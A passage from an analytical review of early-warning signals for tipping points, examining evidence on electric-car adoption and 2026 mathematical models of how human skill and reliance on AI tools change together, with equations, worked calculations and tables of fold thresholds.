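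The question about S-shaped growth also remains open. In the earlier worked example, the low equilibrium rose by only about three percentage points before it vanished. By contrast, electric cars' share of new-car sales in the UK rose from 0.7% in 2019 to 16.5% in 2023, and their share of enquiries on Auto Trader doubled between 2022 and 2023. *Exponential adoption of battery electric cars* concludes that early adoption worldwide is exponential, although it also suggests that cascades of tipping points may contribute. In simple exponential growth from a small base, there is no stable low share for the market to leave. A fold could still fit the data if falling prices moved the low equilibrium upwards quickly, but the theory behind the indicators assumes that it moves slowly.

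Grimalda raised a related objection from economics. A car market might have a continuous range of equilibria, from no electric cars to only electric cars, each with supply equal to demand at some price. A falling price would then move the market gradually along this range. He suggested that a coordination game between buyers and manufacturers could produce two separate equilibria, because each side gains from choosing electric cars only if the other does.

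Boulton and colleagues welcomed this and noted that steam, electric and petrol cars coexisted in the early 1900s before similar feedbacks helped petrol take over. They therefore considered all the conditions for alternative stable states to be met. The example supports strong increasing returns, but these could also have locked in petrol by chance, as in a Pólya urn, without a fold bifurcation.

Grimalda also thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict a switch to electric cars from a few slow recoveries in advert views. In response, Boulton and colleagues say only that some price ranges "may have" passed a tipping point, and they call for further tests of the method in the published article. They also note that electric cars' share of new sales seemed to level off in 2023, which they attribute to an unusual recovery of the whole market after the pandemic. They report that the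 share rose to over 18% in 2024.

### Ageing, market growth and changing noise

Ageing is the easiest alternative to reject, because each day's view share counts only that day's views, and the variance rose, whereas ageing would make it fall. The same test would be less convincing for the share of electric cars among all cars on the road, because that share includes purchases made over many years.

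Larger shocks alone cannot explain the rise in autocorrelation if they are independent and frequent, but a rare, large shock can raise the measured value. Suppose ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and an autocorrelation of 0.3. A single spike of three points that fades by 20% a day would raise the measured autocorrelation to about 0.53 and nearly double the variance. Both would stay high until the spike dropped out of the window two years later.

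Baumgärtner made this objection in general terms, and the dates of the five events support it. The first two-year window ends around the start of 2020 and contains none of the events. By June 2022 the window contains four, and the last windows contain three. The indicators could therefore rise simply because more spikes entered the window. Boulton and colleagues observe that the events generally made autocorrelation jump.

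They replied that the increases persist with shorter windows, which contain fewer events, and with a narrower smoother, which removes more of each spike. This is partly convincing, but five events concentrated in the second half of the record would produce a rising trend with many choices of window.

The shuffling test doesn't settle whether the market showed critical slowing down. Baumgärtner complained that it discards the data's autocorrelation, and Boulton and colleagues answered that they did this deliberately, to see what trends chance alone could produce. Their test shows that data without autocorrelation would seldom produce such trends. A more relevant comparison would use simulated records with autocorrelation, a constant recovery rate and the same clusters of spikes. Shuffling also spreads large fluctuations evenly over time, so the test would find a significant rise in variance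 even in a market that merely became noisier.

Market growth is harder to exclude. Suppose the view share varies for two reasons. Public interest fluctuates by 10% of its usual level, with 90% of each deviation surviving to the next day, and the independent choices of many viewers add unrelated noise each day. If both sources have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points when the average share is 1%, the day-to-day autocorrelation is 0.45. When the average share reaches 4%, the standard deviation from interest has also quadrupled, to 0.4 points, but the standard deviation from viewer noise has only doubled, to 0.2. Autocorrelation is now 0.72 and the variance is ten times higher, although interest recovers as fast as before.

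The main explanations therefore predict the following patterns:

| Explanation | Variance | Autocorrelation | What would help identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching fold with steady shocks | Rises | Rises | The two rises match in size, and recovery from similar shocks slows |
| Ageing share | Falls | Rises | The share is cumulative |
| Larger independent shocks | Rises | Flat | Recovery takes as long as before |
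| A few large spikes | Jumps | Jumps | Both fall when the spikes leave the window |
| Growing market with mixed noise | Rises | Rises | Variance falls once fluctuations are divided by the average share |

Boulton and colleagues report rising variance and autocorrelation, which is consistent with a fold but also with spikes and market growth. Comparing the sizes of the two increases would be a stricter test. In the turnover model, if autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.7 because recovery has slowed, the variance should nearly double. A much larger increase would mean that the disturbances had grown as well. In the example of market growth, the variance would fall by more than a third if each day's deviation were divided by the average share. Boulton and colleagues report neither comparison, though both require only data they already have. They do acknowledge that the indicators generally require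 the disturbances to be white noise (independent shocks of constant strength), and that these disturbances are not.

### The same test on car sales

*Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles* (Mercure, Lam and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a replication, though its team included all three researchers from the Auto Trader study. They applied the method to the monthly market share of combustion cars. They ended each record at the start of 2020, just before that share fell abruptly in Europe and China, and used a 66-month window, half the length of the record. Autocorrelation and variance both rose strongly in China and in the combined market of Germany, the UK and France. The US showed no consistent signal, and the combustion share there did not fall abruptly afterwards.

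The American result provides a comparison with a market that did not shift. Results for individual countries are less consistent. According to Global Tipping Points (2023), a large assessment that Lenton led, both indicators rose in the UK, France and China, but the change in autocorrelation was "not convincing" in Germany, where combustion cars lost share just as abruptly. The method missed one of the four shifts and correctly gave no alarm in the American market. Five markets are too few to estimate how often the method fails, and because the window is half as long as the record, each market provides only two non-overlapping estimates.

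Ending the records in 2020 also required knowing when the shift happened. A forecaster in 2018 would have had a shorter record and no obvious way to choose the window. Market growth is a possible explanation here too, because the combustion share is what remains after electric cars and other alternatives are counted. As those alternatives grow from almost nothing, their fluctuations also appear in the combustion share.

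Besides the indicators, Mercure and colleagues consider the rapid growth of electric-car sales, the approach of cost and price parity, and the falling number of combustion models on offer. In their simulations of current policies, electric cars dominate the fleets of Europe and China by 2050 but not those of the US or India. The simulations assume that people are more likely to choose a technology with a larger market share and that costs fall as production accumulates, so they are not independent evidence that these feedbacks are strong enough to create two stable states.

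Mercure and colleagues conclude that the European Union and China have passed the tipping point or will reach it within the next few years. The University of Exeter's headline, *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*, leaves out the second possibility. Independent researchers would struggle to check the advert study because Auto Trader owns the data and has not made them public.

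### False alarms in social data

Social data can become more autocorrelated for reasons other than slow recovery. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) gives the example of Twitter posts, which can become more strongly autocorrelated because a holiday or another known event is approaching. An analyst who didn't account for the event might mistake ordinary anticipation for a sign of an approaching tipping point. In the car market, a government ban announced years ahead could have a similar effect.

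Expectations can also prevent a warning. Grimalda pointed out that if every government announced a ban on fossil fuels from tomorrow, the system would tip overnight. Boulton and colleagues agree that such rapid change could eliminate any warning, but they argue that emissions rules and bans have put gradual pressure on the car market.

Global Tipping Points also warns that continuous social data are often unavailable. Surveys and interviews are expensive, so researchers rarely repeat them often enough to measure recovery. In work on food crises, satellite readings of soil moisture every 3.5 days gave more accurate warnings than less frequent data. Repeated false alarms about social tipping points could also lead the public to distrust later warnings, as failed predictions of famine and of peak oil did.

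Financial markets provide frequent data, but the indicators have had mixed success there. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) tested them on retail investors' daily trades, using 20-day windows to predict when the effect of institutional trading on prices would turn from positive to negative. A score that combined autocorrelation and variance had no statistically significant predictive power (p = 0.143). The indicators scored between 0.504 and 0.560 at distinguishing days with a coming change from days without one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to herding among investors, which starts too suddenly for a signal to accumulate.

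## One user and one AI tool: models of skill and reliance

Several 2026 papers give explicit equations for how one person's skill and delegation to AI change together, but there are hardly any long-run data to fit them to. Researchers who studied the car market, by contrast, had years of data but had to assume the response function. Two of the 2026 models contain a fold bifurcation, and in both the fold depends on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured.

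### Competence and reliance

Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, describes a user with two numbers between zero and one. Competence, c, is how well the user would perform without the tool. Reliance, x, is the probability that the user hands a given step of a task to the tool, so it corresponds to the level of delegation. With his baseline numbers, the two change as follows:

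dc/dt = (1 − x)(τ − c) − 1.2xc

dx/dt = 3a·T(c)·(1 − x) − (1.1 − a)x

In the first equation, the steps that users perform themselves build competence towards a ceiling τ, and the steps they hand over to the tool erode that competence. Krakauer calls τ the tool's transparency, meaning the fraction of its workings that a user could reconstruct mentally. In the second equation, the control parameter a is the tool's availability, which runs from 0 to 1. Reliance grows when the tool is available and the user is tempted to use it, and it fades faster when the tool is less available.

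The temptation T(c) follows an S-shaped curve:

T(c) = 1/(1 + e^(12(c − 0.5))).

It is about 0.08 at a competence of 0.7 and about 0.92 at 0.3. Handing over more work lowers competence, and lower competence increases the temptation to hand over still more.

### Two folds and a hysteresis loop

Solving these equations for a fully transparent tool gives two stable states over a wide range of availability:

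| Availability a | Competence in the competent state | Recovery rate of that state | Competence in the dependent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

When availability rises to about 0.87, the competent state meets an unstable equilibrium and disappears, and the user's competence falls from about 0.91 to 0.07. Lowering availability back to 0.6 raises competence only to 0.19. Competence returns to nearly 1 only when availability falls below about 0.38, where the dependent state also disappears.

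The same two folds explain the effect of prior training. A user who starts with no competence becomes dependent whenever the dependent state exists, which is above 0.38. A well-trained user stays competent as long as the competent state exists, which is up to 0.87. Between these values, two people with identical access to the same tool can remain in opposite states because one learned the skill first. Krakauer concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents.

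Tests of unaided skill would give little sign of the approaching collapse. As availability (a) rises from 0.6 to 0.86, competence falls by only five points, while the recovery rate falls by about 85%. The fold causes only part of this slowing. Even without temptation, excess reliance would fade more slowly, because people are slower to give up a tool that is more readily available. The rate at which it would fade, 1.1 − a, falls from 0.5 to 0.24.

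The slowing would also take a long time to observe. Krakauer estimates from published research that cognitive skills have a half-life of about 48 days without practice. If full reliance erodes skill at that speed, one unit of time in the model is about 83 days. A small disturbance then takes about five months to shrink by half at an availability of 0.6, but more than two and a half years at 0.86. Distinguishing the recovery rate at 0.6 from the rate at 0.8 would take about 20 years of observation at each level, according to the earlier formula for the standard error of a recovery rate. A study therefore could not rely on one person's ordinary fluctuations, but it could pool many users or deliberately disturb their habits.

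### Opaque tools and costly skills

Prior training protects a user's skill only if the tool is transparent enough. At an availability of 0.6, the equations have no competent state when transparency, τ, is below about 0.89. Krakauer gives satellite navigation a τ of 0.25 and concludes that it erodes even an expert navigator's skill.

This conclusion follows largely from the first equation. If x is zero, the equation reduces to dc/dt = τ − c, so the competence of an expert who never handed over a step would still decline to 0.25. Krakauer restricts the model to people who always work with tools, and in his simulations no user starts with more competence than τ. The model therefore cannot represent a navigator who learned from maps and keeps practising without the device.

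He places language models in one of two positions, depending on how people use them. Users who reconstruct and check the output can absorb the method and improve. When users accept answers uncritically, he treats the tool as far too large to internalise.

Krakauer also includes a cost C of learning and maintaining a skill, which slows learning and drains existing competence. As C increases, the range of availabilities with two stable states shifts lower and narrows, disappearing when C reaches about 0.86. Above that value, competence declines smoothly as availability rises, there is no hysteresis, and no amount of prior learning prevents the decline. At C of about 0.86, upkeep alone would limit someone who never used the tool to a competence of about 0.73.

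The most costly skills in the model therefore erode without a sudden collapse. This is closer to the account in *Brainrot* (2026), which describes deskilling from generative AI as gradual and partial, with skills weakening as people practise them less.

### The evidence for two stable states

Krakauer grades the published support for each part of his model and rates the evidence for skill decay as the best. A meta-analysis of 53 studies found almost no loss immediately after training but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. He also rates the evidence on reliance as strong. In experiments, people who expected to have access to information later remembered less of it, and people who had used the internet for one question were more likely to use it for the next.

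Krakauer grades the support for bistability as only "moderate; indirect". The evidence comes from aviation, where pilots who seldom fly by hand lose confidence and so prefer the automation, which gives them even less practice. He acknowledges that this evidence is correlational and treats bistability as a prediction still to be tested. Like the network effect in Cabral's model, such feedback creates two stable states only if it is strong enough. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for populations, where skill erosion alone does not produce bistability.

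Some of Krakauer's higher evidence grades seem generous. He rates the evidence that prior learning raises the collapse threshold as strong, but he illustrates the untrained end of the curve with automation-dependent airline pilots, who are extensively trained. He also places his examples on the curve by judgement, without measuring anyone's competence or availability on the model's scales.

None of these studies measures how sharply temptation rises as skill falls, which in the model is the number 12 in T(c). Solving the equations with other values, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives the following folds:

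| Steepness of temptation | Dependent state vanishes below | Competent state vanishes above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No fold | No fold |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 12 (baseline) | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.36 | Never |

A trained user's competence collapses at some level of availability only if the steepness is between about 6.1 and 14.3. Below this range competence declines smoothly, and above it a competent user is tempted so little that even constant availability does no lasting harm. All the curves in the table agree with the experimental finding that people offload more when they are less able. The fold therefore comes from the chosen functional form, though the evidence makes the underlying feedback credible.

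The figure of 0.87 is also hard to interpret because nobody has defined a unit of availability. Krakauer regards ubiquitous AI as high availability, but we cannot tell whether a chatbot on every phone corresponds to 0.8 or 0.95.

### Raising and then lowering availability

Krakauer proposes a direct test in which researchers make a tool more available to a group of people until their unaided skill collapses, then make it less available again. If he is right, the skill will return only when the tool is much less available than it was when the skill collapsed.

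A gap between the two thresholds would not be enough to show bistability. Skills take months to decay and rebuild, so if the researchers changed availability every few weeks, competence would lag behind in both directions and produce a gap even with a single equilibrium. They would have to hold each level until competence stopped changing, or repeat the experiment more slowly and check that the gap did not shrink. At the speeds estimated above, this could take years. It would also be hard to justify for any skill that participants need, since the hypothesis is that they will struggle to regain it.

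His other prediction may be easier to test. Two groups would take the same courses, but one would get the tool before learning the skill and the other afterwards. If there is a single equilibrium, the groups should converge once they have the same access, but if there are two stable states, the difference can last. A short study could not distinguish a permanent difference from slow convergence, which was also a problem in the quiz experiments.

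### Krakauer's population game

Krakauer also models a population in which each person either learns a skill or outsources it to a tool. If y is the fraction who have learned it,

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(cost of outsourcing − cost of learning).

The cost of outsourcing includes the risk that the tool fails. He assumes that a tool with few users is less reliable, so its failure rate rises from zero when everyone outsources to 60% when nobody does. With his illustrative costs, the threshold is about 41%. If more people than that have the skill, everyone eventually learns it, and if fewer do, everyone eventually outsources. Both outcomes are absorbing states because the factor y(1 − y) is zero once everyone has made the same choice.

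He describes this collective lock-in and the individual's hysteresis as one phenomenon at two scales, but the game has no fold. As the cost of acquiring the skill rises from his value of 10, the threshold also rises, reaching 100% at a cost of about 11.8, where universal competence becomes unstable. The recovery rate falls to zero in proportion to the distance from this point, whereas near a fold it would fall as the square root of the distance. The game therefore gives a warning of the kind usually associated with folds, even though the outcomes on either side are absorbing states. He grades the evidence for it as strong, but his source is research on how automation displaces workers from tasks, which does not test whether a threshold exists.

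Krakauer separately argues in the paper that a tool will take over the choice of goals if people are unsure what goal to pursue and the tool is better than they are at both resolving that uncertainty and doing the task. He considers this irreversible because the tool's model is too large for a person to learn. The argument compares how quickly the person and the tool would reach a goal and does not describe a gradual transition, so it provides no recovery rate to monitor.

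### Fluid reasoning and accumulated knowledge

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, model broad abilities instead of a particular skill. Fluid reasoning, X, is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and Y is accumulated knowledge, which psychologists call crystallised intelligence. Both use a scale like that of IQ scores, and time is in years. Without AI,

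dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X.

Reasoning and knowledge each fade on their own but support each other, and they settle at about 88 and 105, respectively. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the coefficients to reproduce an illustrative life course from age 20 to 60, not to fit a data set.

AI enters by changing the coefficients. Machine capability quickly reaches a ceiling of K₀ + 0.22X + 0.31Y, where K₀ is the part that does not depend on human abilities. If R is the ratio of machine capability to a combined human score, each coefficient changes by

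(maximum change) × R⁴/(R⁴ + 1).

This S-shaped expression is called a Hill function. Jolakoski and colleagues used published benchmark scores for a frontier AI model to estimate R at about 0.54. At that value, the change is 8% of its maximum.

To produce a fold, they assume that AI weakens the support that reasoning gives to knowledge, with a maximum change of −1.5 times the normal support. As machine capacity K₀ rises, knowledge falls, which lowers reasoning. The combined human score then falls faster than machine capability, so R rises and the support weakens further. The stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and vanishes at K₀ = 11.98.

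As K₀ approaches the fold, the recovery rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance raised to the power 0.462, close to the square-root law's 0.5. A disturbance takes 28 years to shrink to about 37% of its size when K₀ is 2 below the fold, and 431 years when it is 0.005 below. Without AI, this already takes about 20 years, and 28 years is most of a working life. Jolakoski and colleagues regard the slowing as a theoretical prediction, not yet something to monitor, because their model leaves out random fluctuations and differences between people.

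Beyond the fold, no equilibrium with positive knowledge remains. Knowledge in this model falls until the scores are no longer meaningful, whereas the dependent user in Krakauer's model keeps a low but stable competence. A fold therefore does not imply two usable stable states. Here the usual hysteresis loop is incomplete because society has no lower state to settle in and later recover from.

The fold occurs at a reasoning score of 51 and a knowledge score of 33. The knowledge score is already below the range of 40 to 140 that Jolakoski and colleagues treat as interpretable. An average adult whose knowledge score fell from 105 to 33 would have lost nearly five standard deviations.

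### Assumptions behind the second fold

Jolakoski and colleagues systematically varied AI's effects on the coefficients rather than fitting them to data, and they know of no multi-year record of human ability under sustained AI use. Even the direction of the effects is an assumption. In one set of calculations, AI directly reduces reasoning but also strengthens reasoning's contribution to knowledge. Compared with results under the normal coefficients, reasoning and knowledge both decline if the second effect is smaller than the first, and both improve if it is at least 1.89 times as large.

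The fold also requires a large maximum effect. If the other coefficients stay the same, it first appears when the maximum change is −1.234 times the normal support. At that value, sufficiently capable AI would make reasoning reduce knowledge. If AI could at most remove the support, a maximum change of −1, there would be no fold within the range of machine capability that the model covers.

That threshold depends on how much knowledge people would retain without any contribution from reasoning. In the calibration, a constant source provides 13% of the upkeep of knowledge. The required change shrinks to −0.890 with no constant source and grows to −1.866 with a 30% share. Jolakoski and colleagues point out that longitudinal data on ageing cannot identify this share.

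The fold also depends on the power of 4 in the Hill function, which they chose to keep AI's influence weak at first and then make it rise steeply. With a power of 2 and everything else unchanged, the fold disappears and knowledge falls smoothly as K₀ rises. The decline is still severe, with a score of about 25 at a K₀ of 12, but no equilibrium vanishes. Here too the fold follows from the chosen form, and the evidence for it is weaker than for Krakauer's, since experiments at least support the individual links in his feedback loop.

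With other parameter values, the model's equilibrium loses stability through a Hopf bifurcation, after which reasoning and knowledge rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years.

### Greater dependence without a fold

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, better AI can make dependence more likely, but the high-skill and low-skill outcomes are both stable at every level of AI skill between zero and one. The level of delegation p changes in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference between the learner's expected error and the AI's. A learner who starts at p = 0 therefore never begins to delegate, as in the adoption model without random choices.

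The boundary between dependence and independence shifts with the AI's skill. At the model's default rate of skill loss, a learner whose skill equals the AI's becomes dependent after delegating more than a third of tasks if that skill is 0.5, but after only about 5% if it is 0.9.

Recovery also slows as AI skill rises. Near the high-skill state, a small amount of delegation fades at a rate proportional to (1 − AI skill)², so it fades 25 times more slowly at an AI skill of 0.9 than at 0.5. An observer who noticed this slowing could correctly infer that the learner had become easier to tip into dependence, but could not use it to predict the date of a fold, because the recovery rate reaches zero only when the AI makes no errors.

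## Reliance on AI across a population

People also decide whether to use AI by looking at what others gain from it, so reliance can spread between people. Three 2026 models of this process each have one lasting state in which most people work unaided and another in which most depend on AI. The rate at which people change how they work without copying anyone, a small term in the equations, largely determines whether the unaided state ends in a fold.

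### Imitation, practice and crowding

The most detailed of the three is *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, which the physicist Giacomo Frigerio and colleagues released in October 2026. In its model, each person does a task either unaided or with AI. The benefit of unaided work is b_h·s, where s is the person's skill. The benefit of AI-assisted work is b_a − c·x regardless of skill, where x is the adoption share, here the fraction of people using AI, and b_a is the benefit when hardly anyone else uses it.

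The term c·x is a crowding penalty. AI outputs tend to resemble one another, so where originality matters, each output is worth less as more people use AI. Frigerio and colleagues cite a short-story experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI improved individual stories but made them more alike.

Skill grows towards 1 in people who work unaided and decays towards a floor, η, in people who use AI, both at rate ε. From time to time, each person compares payoffs with someone chosen at random and may copy that person's way of working. People are only slightly more likely to copy someone who earns more. In the main simulations, the probability of copying someone who earns 0.4 less is 45%. People also switch spontaneously, in either direction, at a low rate m.

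In a large population, this gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b_a − c·x − b_h·s) + m(1 − 2x)

ds/dt = ε(1 − (1 − η)x − s),

where s is now the average skill. The factor x(1 − x) appears because copying changes nothing unless the two people work differently.

### The condition for two stable states

Once skill has settled, its average is 1 − (1 − η)x, and the payoff advantage of AI is b_a − b_h + Γx, where

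Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c.

Each additional AI user lowers average skill, which makes unaided work less attractive, but also adds to the crowding. Γ is the net feedback. Setting dx/dt to zero and solving for b_a gives every equilibrium:

b_a = b_h − Γx + m(2x − 1)/(x(1 − x)).

If this curve always rises with x, each level of AI benefit has a single equilibrium, so bistability requires the curve to fall somewhere. Its slope is −Γ + m(1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²), which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 8m − Γ. Two stable states are therefore possible only if Γ is greater than 8m.

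The default values are b_h = 1, c = 0.25, η = 0 and m = 0.002, so Γ is 0.75, well above the required 0.016. As the AI benefit slowly rises, adoption increases gradually to about 5%. At a benefit of about 0.925, the low equilibrium vanishes in a fold and adoption jumps to more than 99%. Adoption drops back only when the benefit falls to about 0.325. Average skill follows the same loop inverted, falling as adoption rises and recovering as adoption falls. If AI-assisted work preserved at least 73% of full skill, neither fold would exist at these settings.

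The rule Γ > 8m applies only when the penalty grows in proportion to adoption. If the penalty is negligible at low adoption and severe at high adoption, a population can jump from unaided work to partial reliance even when Γ is zero. For example, with a penalty of x² and an AI benefit of 0.85, about 82% of people use AI in the upper state. If the penalty instead rises steeply at low adoption and then levels off, a substantial minority can already be using AI in the lower state, and the population jumps from there to near-complete reliance.

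### The role of spontaneous switching

When m is zero, people change how they work only by copying, so all-human and all-AI work are absorbing states, like the two outcomes of Krakauer's population game. With spontaneous switching, neither state is absorbing, and folds can appear. Solving the equilibrium equation for several switching rates shows how the range with two stable states shrinks:

| Switching rate m | Decisions that are spontaneous | Unaided state lost above | High-AI state lost below |
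|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.00 (no fold) | 0.25 (no fold) |
| 0.002 | 0.05% | 0.925 | 0.325 |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 0.094 or more | 2.3% or more | Adoption rises smoothly | Adoption falls smoothly |

If people spontaneously changed their way of working in just one of every 44 decisions, there would be no tipping point. This figure is low because payoffs guide imitation only weakly in the simulations. If people more reliably copied whoever earned more, the folds would persist under more spontaneous switching. In the earlier turnover example, the folds persisted until half of all choices were random.

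Spontaneous switching is surely not zero for real AI systems. Employers install them and office software now includes them, so people try AI without being persuaded by another user. The model assumes that people stop using AI spontaneously just as readily, which is less obvious. If they sometimes start spontaneously but never stop spontaneously, the unaided state still ends in a fold, but the all-AI state becomes absorbing again. A population could then tip without any warning in its own history, and no one would be left to teach unaided work.

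### Recovery near the all-human state

When m is zero and adoption is close to zero, the equation for adoption reduces to

dx/dt ≈ −(b_h − b_a)x.

In an otherwise all-human population, a small group of AI users therefore shrinks at the rate b_h − b_a, the benefit of unaided work at full skill minus the benefit of AI. This rate falls to zero as b_a approaches b_h, so critical slowing down occurs without a fold. When the two benefits are equal, the unstable equilibrium meets the all-human state in a transcritical bifurcation, and the all-human state loses its stability. Frigerio and colleagues give the rate in their supplement as part of a stability analysis, but they compute no variance, autocorrelation or other early-warning indicator.

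With no AI users and no spontaneous switching, adoption is exactly zero every day, so its variance is zero and its autocorrelation is undefined. An observer could measure the recovery rate only by giving some people AI and timing how quickly they abandon it.

A population can also cross the threshold without anyone noticing. If the AI benefit rises to 1.1, the all-human state is unstable, but nothing changes until someone tries AI. Even then, AI use will probably die out, because imitation is so random. At the simulations' settings, a single first user has about a 5% chance of setting off a lasting spread. The date of the shift would depend on chance, as in Arthur's model, although the change in conditions made the shift possible.

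A small amount of spontaneous switching makes the slowing measurable. The following is an original calculation from the model's equations. For low adoption, and assuming that skills keep pace with it,

dx/dt ≈ m − (b_h − b_a)x + Γx².

This quadratic has two equilibria, which meet when (b_h − b_a)² = 4mΓ. The recovery rate at the stable one is

k ≈ √((b_h − b_a)² − 4mΓ).

When m is zero, k is again b_h − b_a and falls in a straight line. When m is positive, k follows the square-root law near the fold and reaches zero while AI is still less beneficial than unaided work. The exact values for the default settings are:

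| AI benefit b_a | AI users | Recovery rate, m = 0 | Recovery rate, m = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 2.4% | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| 0.92 | 3.7% | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| 0.925 | 5.2% | 0.075 | 0 |

The percentages in the second column are for m = 0.002, since without switching there would be no AI users. A population of 4,000 would have about 20 users at a benefit of 0.6, with typical swings of 10, and about 40 at 0.8, with swings of 20. The variance quadruples because slower recovery doubles it, and having twice as many users, whose individual decisions add noise, doubles it again.

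Skill tests would give a later warning of an approaching fold than adoption records. When ε is 0.05, one of the slower rates that Frigerio and colleagues use, average skill recovers slowly from a disturbance whether or not a fold is near. The system's slowest recovery rate is 0.049 at an AI benefit of 0.6 and 0.047 at 0.8, and it drops to 0.030 only at 0.9. A brief surge in AI use, however, already fades half as fast at 0.8 as at 0.6.

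### Why individual skills make return easier

The folds at 0.325 and 0.925 come from equations that give every unaided worker the average skill of the population. To check this simplification, Frigerio and colleagues simulated 4,000 people who each had their own skill. They raised the AI benefit from 0.15 to 1.10 in small steps, letting each person reconsider about 1,200 times at each step before measuring, and then lowered it again. The hysteresis loop was much narrower than the equations predicted. A corrected theory that matches the simulation puts the folds at about 0.79 and 0.96.

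People who work unaided get more practice than the average person, so they become more skilled. The size of the difference depends on ρ, the rate at which skills change divided by the rate at which people change their way of working. If people switch back and forth quickly, ρ is small and everybody ends up with similar skill. If they keep to one way of working for long enough, the groups diverge. In the simulation ρ was about 1. At that value, if half the population used AI, unaided workers would have a skill of 0.75 and AI users 0.25, for an average of 0.5.

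Because imitators see the payoffs of unaided workers rather than those of the average person, unaided work loses its appeal more slowly as adoption rises than the simpler equations imply. The skill part of the feedback shrinks by a factor of 1 + ρ, which at ρ = 1 reduces Γ from 0.75 to 0.25. The fold for rising adoption hardly moves, because few people use AI there and almost everyone is highly skilled. When adoption is falling, the few remaining unaided workers are skilled enough to be worth copying, so the population returns to low adoption at an AI benefit of 0.79 instead of 0.325.

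This easier return depends on the questionable assumption that people decide whether to copy others by looking at what those others earn. Just before the population tips back, about 91% of people use AI, and their average skill is less than 0.05, compared with about 0.54 for unaided workers. An AI user who copies an unaided worker gives up a payoff of about 0.56 and at first earns less than 0.05. People who judged unaided work by their own rusty skills would be much less willing to try it. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based on what people would earn themselves could change the results, and such a rule would probably make return harder.

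In simulations of 500 to 4,000 people, the jumps moved closer to the predicted folds as the population grew, because chance can push a small population across the boundary early.

Frigerio and colleagues suggest estimating ρ from data. With Krakauer's estimate of how fast unpractised skills decay, ρ is only 0.014 if people reconsider their use of AI every day, and the loop keeps nearly its full width. If their choices last several months, ρ is around 1. The loop closes at a ρ of about 2.8, when choices last about 200 days. In this model, collective lock-in is therefore stronger when individuals switch more often.

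A drawback of slow switching is that it divides the population into experts and people with almost no unaided skill. In three simulations with about 40% of people using AI and the same average skill, a small ρ gave nearly everyone intermediate skill, while a ρ of 3 left few people between the extremes, a difference that a national average would not show.

### A dependent state at every level of AI capability

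Jeongju Park and colleagues published *The enrichment paradox* in March 2026. They use AI capability, K, as the control parameter, on a scale where 1 is full human capability. If H is human capability and D is the level of delegation, their equations are

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)(γ(K − H) + δD).

Practice builds capability at a rate set by α, and delegation erodes it at rate β. Delegation grows when AI is more capable than people (with sensitivity γ) and through social pressure (of strength δ). Learning is slow when capability is near zero, because new skills build on existing ones.

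Like Huang and Vishnoi's model, the second equation has no spontaneous switching, so delegation never starts from zero. The autonomous state, with full capability and no delegation, is stable when K is below 1. An unstable equilibrium reaches it at K = 1 and makes it unstable, the same transcritical bifurcation as in Frigerio's model without switching. The dependent state, with no capability and full delegation, is stable at every K. Even if AI became much worse, people with no skill of their own would have no reason to stop using it.

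Park and colleagues nevertheless report a threshold near K = 0.85. In simulations of 100 people, average capability ended above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, at 0.59 when K was 0.85, and at 0.16 when K was 0.9. They attribute the early collapse to noise-induced tipping. The simulated noise also repeatedly moves delegation away from zero, much as spontaneous switching would.

The starting point may matter just as much. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and with about 10% of their tasks delegated, so when K is 0.85 the AI already outperforms most of them, and delegation grows from the first step with or without noise. Rerunning the simulation from full capability would show how much the threshold depends on this choice.

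They also propose monitoring skill measurements for critical slowing down, but their equations suggest that delegation would be better to monitor. Near the autonomous state, delegation recovers at the rate γ(1 − K), which falls by 70% as K rises from 0.5 to 0.85. A disturbance to skill alone recovers at a rate of about α, whatever the value of K. Skill records would show the slowing only indirectly, through fluctuations in delegation, which are absent if nobody delegates.

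The claim that dependence is irreversible also needs qualifying. The paper's supplement gives an estimate of about 2,000 time units for people with no capability to regain half of full capability after the AI is completely removed. Solving the equation with the same numbers gives about 92, because learning speeds up once a little skill has returned. Falling from full capability to 0.01 under full delegation also takes about 92 time units at a forgetting rate of 0.05, which is within the range of the simulations. People in this model stay dependent mainly because they keep choosing to delegate, and requiring them to practice reduces that dependence. When K was 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31.

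Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their estimates of skill decay but not the existence of two stable states or a threshold. Their largest data set, 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries, wasn't used to test for either one. They fitted only the capability equation and took delegation as given, using internet adoption as the measure, so the fit leaves out the feedback from lost skill to further delegation.

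The paper's way of measuring K is also doubtful. It divides AI benchmark scores by expert human scores, which puts GPT-4 at 1 on US medical licensing questions in March 2023. If that value were accurate, the model's autonomous state would have ceased to exist for doctors that month. The paper treats such figures as upper bounds, but a control parameter that may already have passed its critical value is of little use for timing a warning.

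### AI use as a contagion

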